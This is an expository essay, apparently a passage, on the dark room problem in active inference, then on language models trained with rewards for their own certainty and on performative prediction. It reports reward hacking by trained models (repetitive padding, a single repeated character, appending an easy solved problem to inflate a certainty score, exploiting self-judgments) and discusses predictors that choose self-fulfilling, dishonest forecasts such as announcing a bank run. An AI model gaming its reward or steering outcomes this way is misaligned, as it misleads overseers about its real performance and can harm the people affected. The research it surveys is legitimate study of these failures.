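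Friston replies that surprise depends on the animal's model. A dark room minimizes H(s), the entropy of sensations, but an organism minimizes its average surprise under its own model m, which Friston writes as H(s|m). This is the cross-entropy of its sensations relative to the model. The model includes whatever evolution and experience have built into the animal's body and brain. An animal whose model gives food and company a high probability will find an empty room surprising and leave. Friston compares this to arriving at a football match and finding the ground empty. Cave-dwelling species stay in the dark because they have different models.

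SMiRL agents lack this protection because their model is only a record of the current episode.

Friston also cites Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem to support the idea that an organism becomes a model of its environment. But an animal in an unchanging room is an optimal regulator by the theorem's entropy criterion, so the theorem supports the objection at least as well as the reply.

Thornton answers by imagining camera robots at a football match. They all minimize surprise but assign probabilities differently. A pink blob appears in view. In one robot's model, images normally consist of blobs, so that robot does nothing. Another robot's model gives plain areas of color a low probability, so that robot explores the stadium until it finds a tartan flag. A third robot recognizes the blob as a pink elephant on the pitch and flees.

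Friston responds that only one robot would have the lowest average free energy, and that evolution or a designer would select it. The philosopher Andy Clark, the third speaker, objects that this comparison requires a particular environment and period of time, and that the theory specifies neither. Friston says that one could rank the animals in a wood by average surprise, since this is the entropy of their sensory states over time. But that entropy is H(s), which he had said was the wrong quantity. By this measure, an animal that dozes in a burrow ranks above a fox that hunts, provided they live equally long.

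### Can an animal predict its own hunger?

The psychologists Sun and Firestone (2020) revived the debate in *The Dark Room Problem*. They point out that hunger, the obvious reason to leave the room, is highly predictable there. They quote the philosopher Colin Klein, who imagines lying in the room with his eyes shut and easily predicting his future: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die". If an animal's only motive is to reduce prediction error, hunger that it correctly predicts gives it no reason to eat.

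Friston's reply avoids this by assuming that people make predictions about themselves, such as "I don't linger in dark rooms". Sun and Firestone accept that this explains why people leave the room, but worry that it could explain any behavior after the fact. One could say that people dance because they predict that they won't stay still, and give to charity because they predict that they will do good deeds. The psychologist B. F. Skinner similarly said that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing. Noam Chomsky replied that such explanations are either false or trivially true, and Sun and Firestone think the same is true of explanations based on self-prediction.

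They also ask why a thirsty person should drink. Drinking would make the prediction "I will drink" come true, but the person could remove the prediction error just as well by dropping the prediction. One solution is to make some predictions impossible to revise. But people choose not to drink when the water is unsafe or they are fasting, apparently by revising this kind of prediction.

Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020), in *Controlled Optimism*, answer that some predictions are optimistic and that the brain holds them with high confidence. For example, the body predicts adequate blood sugar even during a famine, so the prediction error persists until the person eats. Some of this confidence is innate, and some comes from habit or other people. In a hunger striker, political expectations temporarily outweigh signals from the stomach. They say the theory is testable because, once a scientist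 specifies an organism, its environment and its initial expectations, everything else must follow from minimizing long-term prediction error.

In *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone respond with a "Homeostatic Room", where a drip and a thermostat keep every bodily signal at its predicted level. They doubt that anyone would stay there either. One could add optimistic predictions about friends and hikes, but calling them optimistic assumes that the person wants them to come true, and predictive processing was supposed to do without separate desires.

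Unwelcome predictions are another difficulty for the idea that people act to make their predictions come true. Someone who expects to drink too much tonight may carry less cash or ask friends to keep watch. The idea implies that this expectation should make them drink more.

Even some defenders of Friston's original reply dislike the appeal to optimism. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* (2024) argues that surprise relative to a model is enough to answer the objection. An animal that seeks out dark rooms also expects to reach its usual states, and it would be odd to call that optimism.

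### Does the long run make animals curious?

*Curious Inferences* (Seth, Millidge and colleagues, 2020) gives a different reason to leave. Exploring increases prediction error now, but the animal learns about its surroundings and can predict them better later. An animal that minimizes surprise over the long run should therefore be curious.

Sun and Firestone reply that Seth and colleagues don't say whether the long run is a day, a lifetime or the history of a species. People reread poems they know well, and a terminally ill patient may take a long-planned trip, though neither activity is likely to improve later predictions much. Seth and colleagues concede that their approach may not explain poetry reading in detail. They regard the free energy principle as a framework for producing testable models, for example of eye movements, rather than a hypothesis that an experiment could refute. Sun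 and Firestone answer that one can still ask which parts of mental life the framework explains.

The argument for curiosity also assumes that the animal cannot stay in the dark room indefinitely, or that its model makes darkness surprising. If nothing ever changed and the model gave darkness a probability of 1, the animal's surprise would be zero for as long as it stayed, and learning could not reduce it further. Seth and colleagues get a stronger result by having the animal minimize a different quantity, expected free energy, which rewards gaining information separately.

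### Expected free energy

An animal planning ahead doesn't yet know what it will observe, so it has to score each policy by the observations it is likely to produce. Let O be the future observation and S the state of the world that causes it. The expected free energy of a policy π is

G(π) = KL(Q(O|π) ‖ P(O)) + E[H(O|S)]

Q(O|π) gives the probability of each observation if the animal follows policy π, and P(O) expresses the animal's preferences as probabilities. The first term, which theorists call risk, is zero when the animal expects to make each observation exactly as often as it prefers.

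The second term is ambiguity, the average uncertainty about the observation that would remain if the animal knew the state of the world. Ambiguity is low for a reliable sense of smell, because food always smells like food, and high in thick fog, where the same tree can look like many different things.

The formula has a second form, which Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, also gives. KL divergence is cross-entropy minus entropy, and the entropy of the observation minus its ambiguity is the mutual information between the observation and the state. Therefore, if the animal draws correct inferences from what it observes,

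G(π) = (average surprise under the preferences) − I(S; O)

The animal will thus accept an extra bit of surprise in return for more than one bit of information about the world.

*On the Minimal Theory of Consciousness Implicit in Active Inference* (2024) gives turning on the light in a dark room as an example of reducing ambiguity. This is right if the room is dim, since a chair might look like a cat. But in total darkness the ambiguity of vision is already zero, because everything looks black. The light helps there by providing information about what is in the room. If the room is equally likely to contain a chair or a cat, and the animal has no preference among seeing black, a chair or a cat, turning on the light lowers G by one bit.

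Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, use a version with additional terms for novelty. These terms reward policies that are expected to help the agent learn how the world works, such as where each action leads.

Seth and colleagues say that the information terms arise from the mathematics and are not added ad hoc. Champion (2024), in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, finds the foundations less settled. Researchers justify expected free energy mostly by the intuitive appeal of its forms, and Champion tries to derive four of them from a single definition. One starting definition has no known justification, and another is justified but accounts for only two of the forms.

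### A room with food and a room without

Suppose an animal can observe either food or darkness, and its preferences give food a probability of 0.9 and darkness 0.1. One room provides food with probability 0.7 and is otherwise dark. The other is always dark. The KL divergence for the food room is

0.7 × log₂(0.7/0.9) + 0.3 × log₂(0.3/0.1) ≈ 0.22 bits

and for the dark room it is log₂(1/0.1), or about 3.32 bits. The table also shows what happens with other preferences, in bits.

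| Score to minimize | Food room | Dark room | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.88 | 0 | Dark room |
| KL divergence, prefers food 0.9 to 0.1 | 0.22 | 3.32 | Food room |
| KL divergence, no preference | 0.12 | 1 | Food room |
| KL divergence, prefers darkness 0.9 to 0.1 | 1.49 | 0.15 | Dark room |

An animal with no preference still chooses the food room, because flat preferences give both observations equal probability and the food room comes closer to this than the dark room does. The choice doesn't depend on getting more food, since a room that provided food only 30% of the time would have the same KL divergence of 0.12.

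Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013) show this in *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* by splitting the negative of the divergence into two parts, the entropy of the outcomes and their expected utility. The utility of an outcome is the logarithm of its preferred probability. The objective therefore rewards high entropy, even though the theory began with the idea that organisms keep their entropy low. When outcomes are about equally attractive, the entropy term determines the choice. They suggest that this is why people want more variety when buying chocolate bars than when buying cars.

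In the example, this credit can outweigh a mild preference for darkness. If the animal prefers darkness by 0.7 to 0.3, the food room still scores slightly better, at 0.49 bits against 0.51 for the dark room.

Ambiguity can cancel the reward for variety. If food is either present or absent and the animal always sees which, the ambiguity is zero and the KL figures in the table are also the expected free energies. But if the food appears by pure chance, so that even perfect knowledge of the room wouldn't help predict it, the food room has an ambiguity of 0.88 bits. An animal that prefers food still chooses this room, because its expected free energy is 1.10 bits there and 3.32 bits in the dark room. An animal with no preference gets 1 bit in either room, so it has no reason to leave the dark. Expected free energy therefore rewards variety only when the animal can learn from it, so it doesn't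 attract the animal to a screen full of static.

Matching a preferred distribution can also lead the animal to reject a better room. Suppose a third room always provides food. Its KL divergence from the preferred distribution is log₂(1/0.9), or 0.15 bits, while a room that provides food 90% of the time has a divergence of zero. If there is no ambiguity, the animal chooses the room that leaves it without food one time in ten.

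### Where do the preferences come from?

Reversing the preferences sends the animal to the dark room, although neither room has changed. An animal's departure from a dark room is therefore evidence for the theory only if someone can establish its preferences without watching what it does. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) states that any scheme that optimizes an objective can count as surprise minimization, if one makes the optimal values the agent's preferences. This makes the mathematics widely useful, but unable to show which objective an animal has.

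Past experience is a bad source of preferences. In *The Problems with Prediction*, the philosopher Andrew Sims discusses an objection by Gershman and Daw, who ask whether someone who has always been poor should refuse a winning lottery ticket. If that person's preferences matched a life spent poor 99% of the time, becoming permanently rich would diverge from them by 6.6 bits and staying poor by about 0.01, so the person would refuse the ticket to minimize that divergence. Sims answers that a deeper expectation of having food and resources would outweigh the expectation of poverty.

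Sims thinks such deep expectations must often be innate, because species that live among the same physical regularities expect different things. But then it is unclear why the brain doesn't revise them when they are wrong. If they are instead part of the body, as metabolism is, the theory has to explain how the body interacts with the brain's predictions. Sims looks for an answer in the wider free energy principle, which treats evolution as another process that minimizes surprise. This explains where the expectations come from, but it makes the charge of triviality harder to answer. Sims suggests that the principle may be like the frictionless plane in physics, an idealization that is literally false but useful for building models.

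Evolution could provide an independent test. A biologist could measure the conditions in which a species survives and reproduces, derive its preferences from them, and predict which room it will choose. A wrong prediction would count against that model. But survival and reproduction would then determine the animal's preferences, and surprise would only be a way of describing them. Friston comes close to accepting this in the 2012 dialogue, where he says that dark-room agents "can only exist if they can exist", calls the tautology deliberate, and compares it to the one in natural selection.

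*The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference* (Baltieri and Buckley, 2019) studies the problem with a simulated agent and attributes the paradox mainly to the traditional belief that agents need accurate models of the world. An agent that cared only about accuracy would do well in a dark room, which is easy to model accurately. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* (2018) similarly finds that free energy is lowest when the model fits the world, unless the agent has preferences, in which case the minimum also depends on what the agent needs.

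In 2024 the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith repeated the objection that there is more to life than reducing surprise. Lundh (2026), in a review of *Active Inference*, a textbook by Parr, Pezzulo and Friston, replies that the objection fails because surprise is always relative to a model, and human models include a preference for light. But Lundh doubts that a bacterium's preferences are beliefs about what is likely, and adds that prescriptions cannot be reduced to descriptions. This concession matters because the theory was meant to replace desires with predictions. Klein (2020), in *Predictive Processing*, had complained that the theory's toolkit contained "no desires, no drives, no reward signals".

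In simulations, researchers choose the agent's preferences. Kiefer notes that these preferences work in practice much like an ordinary reward function. Torresan and colleagues write that researchers have given hardly any attention to how to specify them. They compared four kinds of preferences in a grid world and found that agents with intermediate goals performed best overall but learned less about how their environment worked.

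A poorly chosen preference can keep an agent in the dark room. *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* (2024) considers an agent that prefers transitions its model already predicts with confidence. Under the usual formula, the agent would stay where everything was predictable, so the researchers adjusted a scaling parameter to favor actions that would improve the model. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) describes an analogous problem in which a laundry robot that gets internal rewards for cleaning dirty clothes might deliberately soil clean ones so that it could keep washing them.

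## What happens when a language model is rewarded for its own certainty?

The simulated animals in the previous section leave the dark room because a researcher gives them preferences. When developers train a language model to solve mathematics problems, an answer key plays the same role. The model writes several responses to each problem, a program compares each final answer with the key, and the training algorithm makes the correct responses more likely. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

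Answer keys are expensive, and nobody can write one for a problem that no expert can solve. Since 2025, researchers have tried rewarding models based on a measure of their own certainty instead. Accuracy often improves at first, sometimes as much as with a key. If training continues, accuracy usually falls while the reward keeps rising.

### Certainty as a reward

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, reward a response for low average entropy in these distributions. If the response has T tokens and p_t is the distribution before token t, then

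reward = −(1/T) Σ H(p_t)

Suppose a response has two tokens. The model was certain of one and chose the other from two equally likely options. The average entropy is 0.5 bits, so the reward is −0.5.

Majority voting uses only the final answers. The model writes N responses to the same problem, and each response y earns

reward = 1 if y gives the most common of the N answers, and 0 otherwise

Agreement among a model's responses is good evidence that an answer is right when the model's mistakes differ from one another. If a model solves a problem 40% of the time and its errors are spread over many different answers, the most common answer is right. But if 40% of its responses make the same mistake and no other answer is as common, rewarding the most common answer reinforces that mistake.

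*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) uses a third measure, self-certainty. It is the average of KL(U ‖ p), where U is the uniform distribution over tokens and p is the model's token distribution. Entropy corresponds to the reverse divergence, KL(p ‖ U). Other researchers reward the probability of the whole response, or the average log probability of its tokens.

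### Early gains

Prabhudesai and colleagues tested the entropy reward on AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition. The accuracy of Alibaba's seven-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 11.0% to 27.0%. A model can lose points just by presenting its answers in the wrong format, so the researchers also trained a version with a reward for correct formatting alone, which reached 15.6%.

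The model was trained and tested on the same 30 problems. Although it never saw the answers, the result is weak evidence of how it would do on new ones. Only GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, had separate training and test sets. On GSM8K, the entropy reward beat the format reward for three of the six models and did slightly worse for the other three, including Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

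Zhao and colleagues compared self-certainty with an answer key as a reward. On a set of 500 competition problems, a three-billion-parameter model improved from 54.4% to 61.2% with self-certainty and to 63.6% with the key. Majority voting also reached 63.6%. On programming problems, which were not part of the training, the self-certainty model scored 15.3% and the model trained with the key scored 8.5%.

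### The sharpening theorem

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) explains how these rewards change a model's answers. It starts from a common training objective, which is to maximize the average reward minus β times the KL divergence of the new model from the old one. Under the best new model, the probability of each response is its old probability times exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. The adversary behind the exponential cost reweighted outcomes in the same way.

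With majority voting the reward is 1 or 0, so every response with the majority answer gains the same factor. If p is the share of responses that give this answer, its odds change by

p_new/(1 − p_new) = e^(1/β) × p/(1 − p)

Suppose β is 1, so each full update multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.72. One answer starts with a share of 40%, another with 35%, and others make up the rest.

| Full updates | Majority answer | Runner-up |
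|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 35% |
| 1 | 64% | 21% |
| 2 | 83% | 10% |
| 3 | 93% | 4% |

The formula doesn't include the correct answer, so accuracy rises from 40% to 93% if the majority answer is right but falls from 35% to 4% if the runner-up is right.

In the earlier examples with only two outcomes, the tipping point was one half. When there are more possible answers, one can win a majority vote with a much smaller share, because it only has to be more common than each of its rivals. He and colleagues trained a model separately on four problems whose majority answers began with shares of 7% to 15%. After 50 steps, each of those answers had a share of at least 98.5%.

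In practice, a training step covers only part of the distance to the best new model. The proof still holds if every step covers at least some fixed fraction of that distance and the majority answer never changes. The majority answer stayed the same in the four-problem test, where the model wrote 1,024 responses per step, but He and colleagues normally use 8. With 8 responses, the runner-up in the table would initially outvote the leading answer about 36% of the time.

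He and colleagues show that most of the other certainty rewards also depend on a cross-entropy between the model's distribution and a reference distribution. The reference is either uniform or, much as in SMiRL, taken from the model's own output, so it contains no information about which answer is right. He and colleagues sketch, but don't fully prove, an argument that these rewards sharpen the model's existing preferences too. Self-certainty needs a separate analysis.

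### The reward rises and accuracy falls

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model, on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, training with majority voting matched or beat training with the answer key on three sets of competition problems. Then accuracy fell while the share of responses agreeing with the majority kept rising.

The experiments varied the randomness of the responses, the number of responses per problem, the batch size and the penalty for moving away from the original model. Nearly every setting eventually led to a decline. Even with the most stable choices combined, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the problems.

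The sharpening theorem alone doesn't predict this collapse. If the model converged to its initial majority answer on every problem, its accuracy would settle at the initial accuracy of majority voting, which is usually higher than that of a single response. Accuracy can collapse only if majority answers that were initially right become wrong.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, observed this in three Qwen3 models. The majority answers became steadily less accurate before the models' performance dropped sharply. Training on one problem also changes a model's responses to others, so a wrong majority answer can harm performance on other problems. When Wang and colleagues used the answer key to remove the wrong majority answers from training, performance stabilized, which is strong evidence that those answers cause the collapse.

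Keeping the votes fixed doesn't prevent the damage. In an extreme test, He and colleagues had the starting model vote once on 1,024 problems and then updated it 1,024 times using those votes. The reward reached its maximum of 1, and accuracy on all three sets of competition problems fell to zero.

He and colleagues also trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, with average log probability as the reward. On 22 of them, the model's most likely answer stayed right or wrong, and the model became more confident in it. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. For the two that improved, the response with the highest reward was usually correct even though the model's most likely answer was not.

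### Brief answers, padding and a single character

The reward formula affects how a model fails. The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, each at most 1, so rewarding it favors short responses. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token response has a probability of about 0.35 and a 100-token response about 0.00003. In He and colleagues' tests, this reward made responses too short.

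Averaging over tokens removes this bias but rewards padding. The two-token response above has an average entropy of 0.5 bits. Adding six tokens that the model is certain of cuts the average to 0.125 bits without removing the uncertain choice. A model can easily produce such tokens by repeating itself, because the next word becomes nearly certain once a phrase has repeated a few times. The models that He and colleagues trained on token entropy or average log probability filled their responses with repetition. Those trained on self-certainty or majority voting declined more slowly and did not collapse within one pass through the problems.

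Zhao and colleagues saw a more extreme case when they used the entropy reward on Qwen2.5-1.5B, which already tended to repeat itself. After a few updates, the model produced the same character over and over, whatever the prompt. This passive policy gets close to the best possible score because every next token is almost certain.

A three-billion-parameter model reached similar peak accuracy under the entropy and self-certainty rewards, but its accuracy then fell steadily under the entropy reward and held under self-certainty. Training lasted two passes through 7,500 problems, much less than it took for the most stable setting tested by He and colleagues to collapse. The comparison is therefore good evidence that self-certainty fails later than entropy, but much weaker evidence that self-certainty doesn't fail with more training.

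Zhao and colleagues also tried measuring self-certainty with a frozen copy of the original model. After about 100 updates, the model being trained had learned to raise its score by adding a second, already solved problem to the end of its response. Responses became much longer and accuracy collapsed. Using a frozen copy kept the measure of certainty constant, but a response could still score highly by including an easy, irrelevant problem.

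### Shrinking programs

Majority voting is hard to apply to programming because two programs can do the same thing and look completely different. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore tested four rewards based on token probabilities: self-certainty, token entropy, average log probability, and the gap between the two most likely tokens. Two of the researchers, Xuandong Zhao and Dawn Song, had also worked on the self-certainty method. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 6,753 programming problems and, for comparison, also trained it with rewards based on running its programs on real tests.

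| Measure | Early in training | Certainty rewards, step 100 | Real tests, step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response length in tokens | about 7,300 | 731–1,049 | about 5,300 |
| Average surprise per token | 1.05 | 0.10–0.21 | 0.92 |
| Repetition ratio | 0.001 | 0.017–0.030 | 0.002 |

The token-entropy reward initially looked better than real tests. The model trained on it peaked at 16.6% accuracy at step 30, while the model trained on real tests had reached 15.4% by step 100. But the token-entropy model declined to 13.9% by step 160, and the self-certainty model fell to 9.3% by step 200. The model trained on real tests improved with only a small drop in surprise, so it didn't need to become nearly certain of every token to write better programs.

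Responses didn't always shrink. In the paper's appendix, a token-entropy run with 16 responses per problem ended at about 8,100 tokens per response, just under the limit of 8,192, with almost no entropy left. Runs with the same reward but 8 or 12 responses per problem ended at fewer than 1,400 tokens per response. Penalizing the model for moving away from its original distribution generally slowed the decline but did not stop it.

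Certainty also became a weaker sign of correctness. After training on any of the four rewards, the model was more confident in both its correct and its incorrect programs, and the difference in confidence between them was smaller than after training on real tests. Zhao and colleagues had found the opposite in mathematics, where confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better after self-certainty training than after training with the answer key. The two studies used different models and tasks, so the separation may depend on either. It may also depend on how long training lasts.

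Some early gains may have little to do with certainty. In a version of the experiment that allowed longer responses, Jin and colleagues also gave the small model random rewards. The model scored 15.2% with random rewards, 14.5% with the best certainty reward and 18.5% with rewards based on real tests. Random rewards did worse in the mathematics studies. Prabhudesai and colleagues found that they raised AIME accuracy only to 15.6%, the same as the format reward, and Zhao and colleagues found that they severely damaged a three-billion-parameter model.

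### When certainty is a useful guide

The strongest result for certainty in Jin and colleagues' study came from Qwen3-4B, a larger and more capable model. It solved 41.5% of one set of programming problems after training with self-certainty as the reward, compared with 34.6% after training on real tests, and the lead lasted until training ended at step 105. On a set of newer problems, the two methods were almost equal, at 26.3% and 26.5%. A seven-billion-parameter model that specialized in code did worse with every certainty reward than with real tests, so size alone doesn't explain the success.

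It matters more whether the model's confident answers tend to be right before training starts. He et al. compared a base Qwen model with a related one that had already learned from worked solutions. When rewards were based on majority voting, those given to the base model had almost stopped matching the answer key by step 200, while those given to the other model matched it more than 80% of the time throughout training.

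He and colleagues turned this difference into a test for choosing which model to train. They train each model with majority voting and record the step at which the rewards match the answer key less than 1% of the time. Across seven models, those that took more steps to reach this point also gained more from ordinary training with an answer key. The test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than the full training. As defined, it requires comparing the rewards with an answer key, although He and colleagues describe it as not needing one.

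Collapse is less likely with small training sets. Qwen3-1.7B-Base remained stable for 600 steps when trained on 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. He et al. think a model trained on a small set memorizes answers to a few problems and otherwise changes little. After 600 steps on 32 problems, the model's KL divergence from the original was 0.057, about half the value with 512 problems.

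This makes certainty rewards better suited to test-time training, in which a model trains on the same problems it has to solve. When He and colleagues trained the model on 40 competition problems, its accuracy rose and then held steady, both on those problems and on a separate set. Jin and colleagues tried the same approach with 279 programming problems. The collapse came later than with their full training set, but responses still became shorter at around step 70.

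He et al. chose 32 training problems on which almost every initial majority answer was wrong. The model learned the wrong answers, but its accuracy on other competition problems improved. The gain can't have come from learning correct solutions to the training problems. Sharpening can help on a new problem if the model already leans toward the right answer, and learning to finish responses in the expected format could also help.

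Certainty may also be useful as a warm-up. Zhao and colleagues trained a model for one pass with self-certainty and then one with the answer key, and it reached 67.2% on the 500 competition problems, compared with 64.4% after two passes with the key. In programming, Jin and colleagues found no such advantage. A model that switched to real tests after 50 steps of self-certainty reached 15.1%, about the same as with real tests from the start, but one that switched after 105 steps reached only 12.0%. The warm-up could still reduce the number of tests people have to write, provided someone notices when to end it.

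### Adding an outside check

In an August 2026 survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues warn that the less a reward depends on independent evidence, the easier it is to exploit. The evidence doesn't have to cover every problem. Wang and colleagues' method, CARE, obtains correct answers for 20% of the training problems and uses majority votes for some of the rest. It consistently did better than majority voting alone and closed much of the gap to training with a full answer key.

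CARE is designed to use its labels where they will change the training most. Suppose a model gives eight responses to a problem, of which five answer 12, two answer 15 and one answers 20. The training algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the standard deviation. Under majority voting, the responses that answer 12 get a signal of 0.77 each and the others get −1.29. If the correct answer is 15, rewards based on the correct answer would instead give the two correct responses 1.73 each and the rest −0.58.

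Wang and colleagues measure the value of a label by the distance between these two lists of signals, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Here it is 5.3. If all eight responses were wrong, the key would give every response a signal of zero, and the distance would be only 2.8. A correct label is therefore worth more when some of the model's responses are right but the majority is wrong. CARE can't calculate this distance before buying the label, so it trains two small classifiers. One estimates whether a majority vote is right, and the other predicts the distance for the doubtful votes. CARE keeps the votes rated most likely to be right, buys labels where the predicted distance is largest, and discards the other problems.

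A model can also check its own work when checking is much easier than solving. He and colleagues tested this with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Finding an expression may take many attempts, but checking one takes only simple arithmetic. The model wrote an expression, then judged in a separate step whether it was correct, and that judgment became the reward. Although the model judged its own work, whether an expression equals the target doesn't depend on the model's confidence.

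Around step 200, the model began to exploit its own judgments, which became less accurate and then recovered. Meanwhile, the share of puzzles it actually solved kept rising. A version of Qwen3-1.7B trained to follow instructions improved from just over 60% to more than 80% with both of the checking prompts that He and colleagues tried, while the base version improved with only one.

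## Can a predictor score better by making the world more predictable?

A language model rewarded for its own certainty can get more reward while its answers get worse, because the reward doesn't depend on the outside world. Scoring a forecaster against real events avoids this problem only if the forecast can't change the event, and public forecasts often can. A forecast of heavy traffic sends drivers onto other roads, and a forecast that a bank will fail may persuade depositors to withdraw the money that keeps it open.

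### Scoring an honest forecast

A scoring rule gives a forecaster points based on the forecast and the outcome. The rule is proper if forecasters maximize their expected score by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if any other report lowers their expected score. The logarithmic score, which is strictly proper, is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues note in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) that developers train large language models on the negative of this score.

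If outcomes follow the distribution q and the forecast is p, the expected score is

Σ q(z) log p(z) = −H(q) − KL(q‖p)

This is the cross-entropy identity with a minus sign. An honest forecast has p = q, so the KL divergence is zero and the expected score is minus the entropy of the event. A weather forecaster in a desert therefore outscores an equally honest one in a city where it rains every other day. The difference is harmless because neither forecaster can affect the rain. But if the forecast can change q, a forecaster can also score better by lowering the entropy of the event.

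### Announcing a bank run

Suppose a newspaper publishes a forecaster's probabilities for a troubled bank. If the forecast is a 70% chance of survival, most depositors stay calm and the bank survives with probability 0.7. If the forecast is a 99% chance of failure, depositors rush to withdraw and the bank fails with probability 0.99. Both forecasts are honest, because each is correct once the newspaper has printed it. In natural logarithms, their expected scores are

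0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3 ≈ −0.61

0.99 ln 0.99 + 0.01 ln 0.01 ≈ −0.06

A forecaster who wants the highest score announces the run.

The same forecaster would save the bank if a more reassuring forecast could make it survive with probability 0.995, because that forecast would score −0.03. The score rewards certainty about either outcome, so what happens to the depositors depends on which outcome a forecast can make more certain.

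The example assumes that the forecaster knows how depositors will react and chooses a forecast for its effect on them. Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) is about the worry that a machine built only to predict, and trained to reduce its errors, could end up choosing self-fulfilling prophecies. In a reply, *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic*, John Maxwell (2019) suggested that the machine might model the world as containing a successful predictor without recognizing that predictor as itself. It would then have no reason to treat its own forecasts as a way of changing events.

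### Why the best forecast is usually dishonest

With only two possible forecasts, the forecaster at least told the truth. Oesterheld and colleagues show that this is exceptional. In their own bank example, a forecast that gives a run probability p leads to a run with probability

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The forecast is honest when f(p) = p, which happens at 10%, 60% and 90%. The table adds two dishonest forecasts.

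| Forecast of a run | Actual probability of a run | Expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9% | −0.30 |
| 10% | 10% | −0.33 |
| 60% | 60% | −0.67 |
| 90% | 90% | −0.33 |
| 97% | 94% | −0.25 |

The best forecast is about 97%, which is both alarming and false. Exaggerating pays because a proper score is flat at the honest forecast, so a slight misreport costs almost nothing. But if the forecast affects the event, the misreport also makes the likelier outcome likelier still, and that gain is not negligible. At an honest forecast p, the expected score changes at the rate

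f′(p) × ln(p/(1 − p))

This is zero only if the forecast has no influence at that point or p is one half. At 90%, raising the forecast by one percentage point adds about 0.014 to the score.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if a forecast's influence on the outcome varies smoothly and is drawn at random from a broad class, the highest-scoring forecast is almost never honest, unless it gives some outcome a probability of exactly zero. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes and a quadratic score, the highest-scoring forecast was on average a distance of 0.10 from the true probabilities.

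For events with two outcomes, a designer can make the error as small as desired by using a scoring rule whose stakes rise exponentially with the forecast. Such a rule is hard to use. If the actual probability moves by at most half as much as the forecast and the permitted error is 0.01, accuracy has to matter about 360 times as much near a probability of 2/3 as near 1/2. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

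### Stable or optimal?

Machine learning researchers call a prediction performative when it affects the outcome it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) sets out the general theory. In one of its examples, a bank predicts a high risk of default, charges a high interest rate, and so makes default more likely.

Research on performative prediction distinguishes two kinds of model. A performatively stable model has the lowest error on the data its own use produces, so retraining on that data would not change it. A performatively optimal model has the lowest error when each model is judged on the data its own use would produce.

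They illustrate the difference with a coin whose chance of heads depends partly on the prediction. In one version, the model predicts heads with probability 0.5 + θ, and the true probability is 0.7 + 0.2θ. The error is the squared difference between the prediction and the result, where heads counts as 1 and tails as 0. As in the thermostat example, it splits into variance and a squared miss.

| Model | Prediction | True probability | Variance | Squared miss | Expected error |
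|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable (θ = 0.25) | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 | 0 | 0.1875 |
| Optimal (θ = 0.33) | 83% | 77% | 0.1789 | 0.0044 | 0.1833 |

The optimal model's exaggerated prediction is slightly off, but it scores better because it makes the coin more predictable. Repeated retraining leads to the stable model instead. Each round sets θ to 0.2 plus a fifth of its previous value, so if θ starts at 0, it goes to 0.2, 0.24, 0.248 and so on toward 0.25. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges like this if the error function is well behaved and the data don't change too much in response to the model, but otherwise it may never converge.

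Researchers disagree about whether to aim for a stable model or an optimal one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) treats stability as a shortcoming, because a stable model can have a much higher error than the optimal one, and develops algorithms for finding the optimum. Oesterheld and colleagues prefer stable forecasts because these are honest and the forecaster hasn't chosen them for their effects. A 2026 survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, confirms that in general neither stability nor optimality implies the other.

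In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that an algorithm can always efficiently find stable forecasts, meaning ones that match the outcomes they produce, however abruptly people react. But these forecasts may explain none of the variation in outcomes. Suppose a forecast of 50% makes an event's probability 50%, while a forecast of 1% makes it 1%. Both are accurate, but the first is no more informative than a coin toss. Perdomo counts choosing the first as a failure because the predictor could have scored better by steering the outcome. If the event is a bank run, steering toward 1% is also good for the depositors. But if the only alternative to 50% were 99%, the same reasoning would imply that the predictor should forecast 99% and cause the run.

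### Does training teach a predictor to steer?

Ordinary training on a fixed set of past events gives a model no practice at influencing outcomes. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists ways a model could still come to influence them. A model might search over possible forecasts and compare their expected scores. Developers or markets might keep the models that score best, whatever the reason for their success. A model trained only on history might generalize badly once it knows its forecasts have effects. Developers might also build powerful models with methods other than the usual step-by-step adjustment of parameters.

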